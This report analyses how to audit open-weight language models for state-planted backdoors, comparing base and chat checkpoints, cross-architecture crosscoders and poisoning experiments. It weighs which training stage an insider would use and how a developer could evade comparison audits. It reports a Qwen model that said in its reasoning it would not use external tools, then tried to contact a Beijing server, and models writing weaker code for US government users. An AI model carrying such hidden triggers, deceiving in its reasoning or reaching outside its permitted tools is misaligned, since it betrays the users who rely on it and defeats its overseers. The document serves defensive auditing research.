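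An earlier checkpoint is more useful if the conditioning was planted late in pretraining. DeepSeek has in effect published one for V3.1, because it built V3.1-Base by training V3-Base on about 840 billion more tokens. Comparing the two base models could reveal conditioning planted in those tokens, which comparing V3.1-Base with V3.1 would miss. It would still miss conditioning that V3-Base already had, because both models would share it. The difference between the base models would also include everything else learned from those tokens, which is far more to search through than the changes from ordinary post-training. A delayed behaviour also might not show in either base model's answers.

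### The training data as the reference

An auditor with the pretraining text could search it for a suspicious phrase, rather than having to infer anything from the model. The search would show which documents contain the phrase and when the model was trained on them. Only DeepSeek could do this for V3.

Discovering an unknown backdoor by reading is much harder. If 1 in 200,000 documents is poisoned, as in the smallest successful experiment with commands, an auditor would have to read about 600,000 random documents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. Even then, the auditor might not recognise it, because it can look like ordinary technical writing.

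Automatic filters have the same problem on a larger scale. At the 0.1 per cent rate, the Hu experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. A filter that caught 99 per cent of them would leave 5,000, twice as many as the 2,500 that still produced a weak backdoor. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the trigger never appears in the training text, so searching the text for a known trigger would find nothing.

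### Another developer's model as the reference

A model from another company is a better reference in one respect, because its developer chose the training text independently. But an auditor can't simply subtract one model from the other, because their layers may differ in size and their hidden units don't correspond. The auditor first has to find out which features match.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduces a tool for this, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Because ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, this version reserves places for features that only one model has. For models A and B, the reconstructions are

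$$\hat{h}^{A} = \sum_{j \in \text{shared}} f_j\, d_j^{A} + \sum_{j \in A\text{ only}} f_j\, d_j^{A} \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^{B} = \sum_{j \in \text{shared}} f_j\, d_j^{B} + \sum_{j \in B\text{ only}} f_j\, d_j^{B}$$

A feature reserved for model A is not used to reconstruct model B, so training does not push it to become a shared feature. Of the 131,072 features, 5 per cent (6,554) were reserved for each model and the other 90 per cent were shared.

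The two models also have to process matching pieces of text, but they may split it into tokens differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token where the other has "198" and "9". The program extends the shorter piece until both spell the same string, then uses the activations at the last token of each. This worked for more than 99 per cent of a sample of 1,000 texts. The researchers trained each crosscoder on 100 million such pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from chats. Training took about a day on one H100 chip, so the method takes little compute at this scale.

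They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. To see what a feature does, they amplified or suppressed it while the model was answering:

| Model | Feature | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Strongly pro-government statements | Answers about Tiananmen that it normally refuses to give |
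| Qwen3-8B | Separate features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and "debt trap" diplomacy | Official Chinese positions, even on unrelated prompts | No result given |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of US superiority | No notable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses even a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts copyrighted texts but mostly invents them |
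| GPT-OSS-20B | Identity as ChatGPT | Claims to be ChatGPT | No result given |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censored answers |

The political features were specific to their countries. When the researchers amplified them on prompts about other nations, Qwen's answers turned to the Chinese Communist Party and Llama's to the United States. The team expected features of this kind because of earlier work, but nobody expected the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can find something an auditor isn't looking for.

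To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the team trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations. They used the map to transfer the feature to the other model, amplified it in both, and had Claude rate how similar the results were on a scale of 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Qwen's political features and Llama's both received the maximum of 5, as did the three features from the other comparison. The score applies to how a model represents a concept, so Llama may well be able to describe the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a comparable direction that pushes its answers towards them.

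### The number of false leads

Each comparison reserves 13,108 features for one model or the other, and most of those identified as exclusive do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Some are inactive or impossible to interpret, and others probably represent concepts that both models have.

The researchers measured this trade-off on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The new crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than an ordinary one did, but it usually also raised more false alarms. They argue that an auditor should accept this, because missing a danger is worse than wasting a check. Nobody can calculate equivalent error rates for the real models, because nobody has a list of their true differences.

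Claude, a language model, did the first round of checking. It described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and flagged features that might involve censorship, deception, discrimination or other harm. This automated analysis took about 500,000 queries per experiment. People then amplified and suppressed the promising features. This procedure suits political features because the texts that activate them look political. But a feature for the Hu trigger would be most active on file paths, so Claude would probably describe it as harmless.

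Repeated runs did not always find the same features. The researchers trained five of these crosscoders on the Llama and Qwen pair, varying the random seed or the number of reserved features. All five found Qwen's party-alignment feature, four found American exceptionalism, and only two or three found each of the narrower Chinese topics. An auditor should run the method several times before concluding that a feature is absent.

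### Why a comparison with another developer's model does not date a feature

The party-alignment feature could come from Qwen's pretraining, its post-training, or both. Neither the paper nor Anthropic claims to have identified the source. All four models in the study had already been through post-training, so each comparison mixes the effects of every training stage.

Finding the same feature in the DeepSeek model adds limited evidence, because that model is built on Qwen3-8B. Both models could have inherited the feature from Alibaba's pretraining, or DeepSeek could have strengthened or reintroduced it by training on R1's answers, which have political tendencies of their own.

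Comparing the base models of Qwen and Llama in the same way would help locate the feature's source. If the feature were already specific to Qwen's base model, it probably came from pretraining. If it were missing there, the auditor would again have to decide whether post-training created it or only revealed an existing tendency. The dedicated crosscoder is less suited to comparing Qwen's base model with its chat model, because it isolated features poorly in such pairs in preliminary tests.

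A foreign reference can also contain the same planted behaviour. Alibaba and Meta both train on text from the public web, and a poisoned page that both collected could affect both models. The feature would count as shared, just as it would in a comparison of a base model with its own chat version. Like an ordinary crosscoder, this one would also miss a backdoor present in only one of the models if the trigger never occurred in the text used to train it.

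## At which training stage would a state-directed hidden behaviour most plausibly be inserted?

Nobody appears to have published proof that a developer released a model with a hidden backdoor on a state's behalf, so any answer is a judgement about what would be practical. Late post-training is the most plausible stage for inserting a narrow, well-tested trigger into one chat model. Mid-training would suit someone who wanted the behaviour to spread to derived models and to be present in both the base and chat models, so that comparing the two would not reveal it. Web pages that end up in training data are better suited to spreading a general political slant.

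### The public evidence

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek*, state that there is no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. Two committees of the US House of Representatives have since spent seven months investigating Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, suspects that this is true of any AI system and calls the committee's report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks. The report has a classified annex, so the US government may have evidence it hasn't published.

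Several tests have found suspicious behaviour without establishing its cause. The consulting firm Booz Allen asked four Chinese models for code, with and without telling them that the user worked for the US government. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, three of the four wrote less secure code for the government user. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changed most, producing about 130 per cent more vulnerabilities. The fourth, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score in the test, below that of Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors.

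*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports a smaller effect in Qwen3-Coder, whose code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. Both results are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Finding the training stage responsible would require running the same prompts on the matching base model.

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported a case that looked more like espionage. It had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use external tools, but then tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing (The Indian Express, *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*). Cohere's test environment blocked the attempt. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send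 Data To Beijing Server* reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions and that Cohere could not tell whether it was deliberate.

Outside researchers suggested that the model may have learned the behaviour by accident. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on its own cloud servers, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that follow-up research also points to an accident. If so, comparing the base and chat models would reveal a behaviour that post-training added, and an auditor could easily mistake it for a planted one.

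One of Cohere's tests could help show when the model learned the behaviour. Its researchers typed the beginning of a network command, and the model sometimes completed it with the address of an Alibaba server. A base model can also complete commands, so the same test would work on it. If the base model produced the same addresses equally often, the chat model probably learned them before post-training, though post-training could still have taught it to use them unasked.

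*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls accidents of this kind "natural" trojans. A model develops these weaknesses by learning a false shortcut from its data, and an attacker can sometimes exploit them just like planted trojans. The paper is the final report of a multi-year programme on detecting backdoors, funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

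### The stages compared

A state could work through a company's management, through an employee acting in secret, or by publishing web pages without the company's help. Meinhardt and colleagues mention reports that some DeepSeek executives are under travel restrictions, which suggests that the Chinese state has influence over the people who run the company. They also note that DeepSeek seems to have achieved its early success with little direct state support, so we can't assume that the state closely controls its training.

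| Stage | Access needed | Who would know | Precision and testing | Survival | Models that inherit it | Comparison of base and chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | Ability to publish text online | Possibly nobody at the developer | Low | Good for some behaviours | Any built from the base or chat model | Misses or misdates it |
| Mid-training | Selected training data | A few data staff | Moderate | Unmeasured | Any built from the base or chat model | Misses or misdates it |
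| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | One person or a few | High | Mixed results | Those built from the chat model | Can expose it, among many other changes |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, ratings or scoring rules | Probably several people | High if the behaviour is easy to score | Depends on later stages | Those built from the chat model | Can expose it, but there are no model answers to inspect |
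| Last edit | The finished weights | One person or a few | Highest | No later training by the developer | Those built from the edited model | Best chance of exposing it |

The entries on secrecy and precision are estimates, because no developer has published how many employees can change the data or weights at each stage.

### Web data

Planting a behaviour through web pages requires the least access. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, training recipe or chat format and could only add text to the pretraining data. Their backdoor was still present in the finished agents.

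State-controlled text already influences models through their training data, without any secrecy. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data, and evidence that it can affect models' answers about China. American developers also train on web text, so their models are exposed too.

Web pages, however, are a poor way to insert a precise hidden behaviour. The attacker doesn't know which pages the developer will keep and can't test the result before release. The pages are also public, so a researcher could find them, and models from other companies, including Chinese ones, might learn the same behaviour. A state that could give the developer orders would have little reason to accept these disadvantages.

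A behaviour in the base model can spread widely through models derived from it. Meinhardt and colleagues report that, by September 2025, models derived from Chinese ones made up 63 per cent of new derived models on Hugging Face. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. Many of these started from a chat model, so they could also inherit what post-training added.

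People who use a derived model may not know where it came from. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* mentions Cursor and Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's models in customer support. How much such products inherit depends on their own training. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps.

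### Mid-training

Mid-training gives the developer's own staff much more control, because they choose or generate the text. DeepSeek's "agentic data" for V4, for example, is used to teach the model how to act before the company publishes the base. A smaller amount of clean pretraining would also follow the insertion, and Souly and colleagues found that continued clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor.

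Testing the result costs more than it would after fine-tuning. V3's pretraining took about 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, the 840 billion tokens that DeepSeek added to make V3.1-Base would take

$$0.84 \times 180{,}000 \approx 151{,}000 \text{ GPU hours}$$

compared with 5,000 for V3's post-training. A team could practise on a smaller model, but Hu and colleagues found that the strength of a backdoor changed considerably with size.

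No study has measured how well a behaviour planted in mid-training survives. It seems reasonable to expect results like those for pretraining, since the objective is the same and the text comes later in training. To look for such a behaviour, an auditor would need an earlier base model to compare against, as V3-Base is for V3.1-Base.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning examples can specify both the trigger for a hidden behaviour and the response, and few are needed to plant one. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Changing 2 per cent of those refusals, or about 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they almost never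 complied. A change that small would be easy to hide in a commercial fine-tuning set of 1.5 million examples.

The developer can also afford to repeat this stage, because a failed attempt costs little compared with pretraining.

It is less clear whether the behaviour would survive later training. The best-known evidence that it can is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which put the backdoored models described earlier through further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

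Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they read headlines about events after their training data ended. Ordinary training on helpful, harmless and honest answers worked well against this backdoor but poorly against backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

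In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, backdoored models complied with almost no triggered requests after clean preference training. This was true for both DPO and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that here used a reward model trained on preference ratings.

The planted behaviour may explain some of the disagreement. Sanderson and colleagues had taught their models to comply with harmful requests, and the clean preference data paired many such requests with better answers. The trigger was also an ordinary English sentence, so a triggered prompt looked much like the prompts in that data. Ordinary safety training does less to correct a model that writes slightly weaker code for one kind of customer. Such a backdoor might last longer, but these experiments didn't test it.

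Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. They base this on runs in which they also poisoned the preference data. In Qwen3 1.7B, the attack succeeded every time when they poisoned 0.5 per cent of the refusals and 1 per cent of the preference pairs, and 92.8 per cent of the time when they poisoned 1.5 per cent of the pairs alone. But these runs had no clean training between the two poisoned stages, so the second stage may have preserved the backdoor instead of reviving it.

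Another of their experiments makes full removal look more plausible. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on poisoned examples, trained it with DPO on clean data, and then tried to restore the backdoor with a poisoned reward model, but the backdoor stayed largely suppressed. This doesn't prove that it was gone, since another kind of training might have revived it. Reese and colleagues likewise warn that defenders can't be certain a model is clean after an attempted repair.

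### Reinforcement learning and distillation

With reinforcement learning, someone could train in a behaviour without writing any examples of it, but only if the model already produces it occasionally, as R1-Zero did with right answers during its training. To plant a rare behaviour, they would therefore usually need an earlier training stage that gets the model to produce it some of the time.

The PPO results fit this explanation. Poisoning 5 per cent of the preference ratings had almost no effect by itself, but combining it with poisoned fine-tuning examples often worked in the larger models, though not in Qwen3 1.7B. An auditor who examined each dataset separately might consider both harmless.

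Sanderson and colleagues consider DeepSeek's type of reinforcement learning robust to poisoned ratings because it uses a program to score answers instead of outside ratings. That protects against a dishonest ratings supplier, but an employee who can change the tasks or the scoring program could still reward a conditional behaviour. Other employees might notice, because developers watch scores closely during training and investigate unexpected changes.

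A backdoor planted through preference training was more persistent than one planted through fine-tuning. It survived a later round of PPO, but the researchers had poisoned that round too, so the result doesn't show that it would survive clean reinforcement learning. When they planted different triggers through fine-tuning and DPO and put both in one prompt, the DPO trigger dominated.

DeepSeek V4's final model is distilled from specialist models, so a backdoor planted in a specialist might not carry over. It would transfer most directly if the distillation texts contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the specialist's probabilities might look normal and the final model might learn nothing about the backdoor, although subliminal learning could still transfer it. Planting the behaviour during or after distillation would be more dependable.

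### A last edit before release

A developer can make a small further change to a finished model after the main training. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it. This followed a series of signals from the Chinese government about the risks of AI. The change was not secret, but it shows that a company can alter a model for policy reasons shortly before publishing its weights.

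A late edit offers the most precision and possibly the most secrecy. Few people need access, they can test the actual model that users will download, and the developer does no further training that might erase the behaviour. Any evaluation that the company completed before the edit would also miss the behaviour.

An edit made by training only on examples of the hidden behaviour is also the easiest kind to find. The Activation Difference Lens usually identified the subject of such narrow training, though its test models had no backdoor triggers. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on smaller models and with a set of reference models. A checkpoint from just before the edit would be an excellent reference, but the developer would have to publish it.

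Auditors could also compare the downloaded model with the one behind the developer's API. If the developer had altered only the download, the two might respond differently to prompts containing the trigger. Auditors would still need to find the trigger and confirm that both models were meant to be the same version.

### Where China's public rules apply

China openly regulates the political behaviour of AI services, and its rules cover several training stages. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content such as incitement to subvert state power. They also set requirements for pretraining data, fine-tuning data and the people who label examples. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it and correct the problem, including through further training. The measures apply to services offered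 to the public in mainland China and exempt research that isn't.

A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee added numerical tests in 2024. Developers should not collect data from a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. National standards published in 2025 cover the security of generative AI services, of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and of data labelling.

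Together, these rules cover web data, any mid-training data, fine-tuning examples and testing of the finished service. The two refusal limits help explain why a Chinese model might decline one political question and give the official answer to another. Meinhardt and colleagues expect Chinese rules to shape development from data collection through pretraining and fine-tuning.

The rules make political conditioning in Chinese models likely, but they don't require a concealed backdoor. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, which would fit rules aimed at a domestic audience. An auditor should expect many such conditions and shouldn't count them as evidence of sabotage. But the staff who build and test them would have the skills to add a secret condition if ordered to.

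### Early or late insertion

No published study seems to rank these stages for a state that can direct the developer. Researchers who emphasise one stage usually have a different attacker in mind. Hu and colleagues focus on pretraining because outsiders can publish text on the web, and they consider post-training data usually private and safe. Sanderson and colleagues worry about post-training because developers often buy or download the data from third parties. Neither team was trying to predict what an intelligence service would do with an insider's help.

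CrowdStrike's explanation for R1's insecure code is closer to a judgement about a real Chinese model. It most naturally suggests that the behaviour arose in post-training, but CrowdStrike has no result from V3-Base to support that timing.

The argument for early insertion is that a behaviour in the base model can survive later training and pass to every chat model built on it, including those that other companies make. Comparing a chat model with its base also hides the behaviour, because both models have it. The best evidence for survival comes from Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor grew stronger after clean post-training. However, wide distribution gives more people a chance to discover the behaviour, and the attacker can't easily withdraw it.

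Inserting the behaviour late gives the developer more control over it. A developer that wanted to weaken code for a particular foreign customer would want to check that the model did so reliably and did not weaken code for Chinese customers. These checks are easy if the behaviour is added by fine-tuning or a last edit. If the developer also wanted to evade auditors who compare the chat model with its released base, mid-training would be the better compromise, because its own staff would control the data and the published base would already contain the behaviour.

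### How a developer could respond to the comparison

A developer that expects auditors to subtract the base model from the chat model could put the same behaviour into both before publishing them. The lineage tests would still show that the models are related, but the behaviour would largely cancel out in the subtraction. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

A developer that alters the base risks discovery, because outsiders can find the behaviour in the base itself or in their own fine-tunes. The developer also can't change copies that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek published V4-Pro-Base in April 2026, so it can't contain a behaviour that DeepSeek first added for the August update. Auditors should therefore save each base model when it is released and record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. Uren mentions that DoorDash already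 checks model files this way. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, so it can't rule out a behaviour that was there from the start.

A developer could also withhold the base model. This prevents the comparison but is weak evidence of the developer's motives, because many ordinary developers do the same. Alibaba withheld the bases of its largest Qwen3 models, and OpenAI published none for GPT-OSS. Companies may want to stop competitors from building on their work or avoid supporting another model. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba also released its latest flagship Qwen without any weights, at a time when China was considering export restrictions on powerful models.

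How much suspicion withholding deserves depends on how much more common it is among developers with something to hide:

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{withheld})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{withheld})} = \frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{clean})} \times \frac{P(\text{withheld} \mid \text{hidden})}{P(\text{withheld} \mid \text{clean})}$$

Suppose an auditor estimates a 1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If developers withhold the base model for 80 per cent of such models and 40 per cent of clean ones, learning that it is missing raises the estimate to only about 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but the estimate will stay low whenever honest developers commonly withhold base models.

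A change in the developer's release practice would be more informative, such as publishing the base for every model in a family except the one sold to foreign governments. A published base that failed the distance test against its supposed chat model would also be more informative. Either would justify asking the developer for an explanation and, if it didn't want to publish the missing checkpoint, for private access to it.
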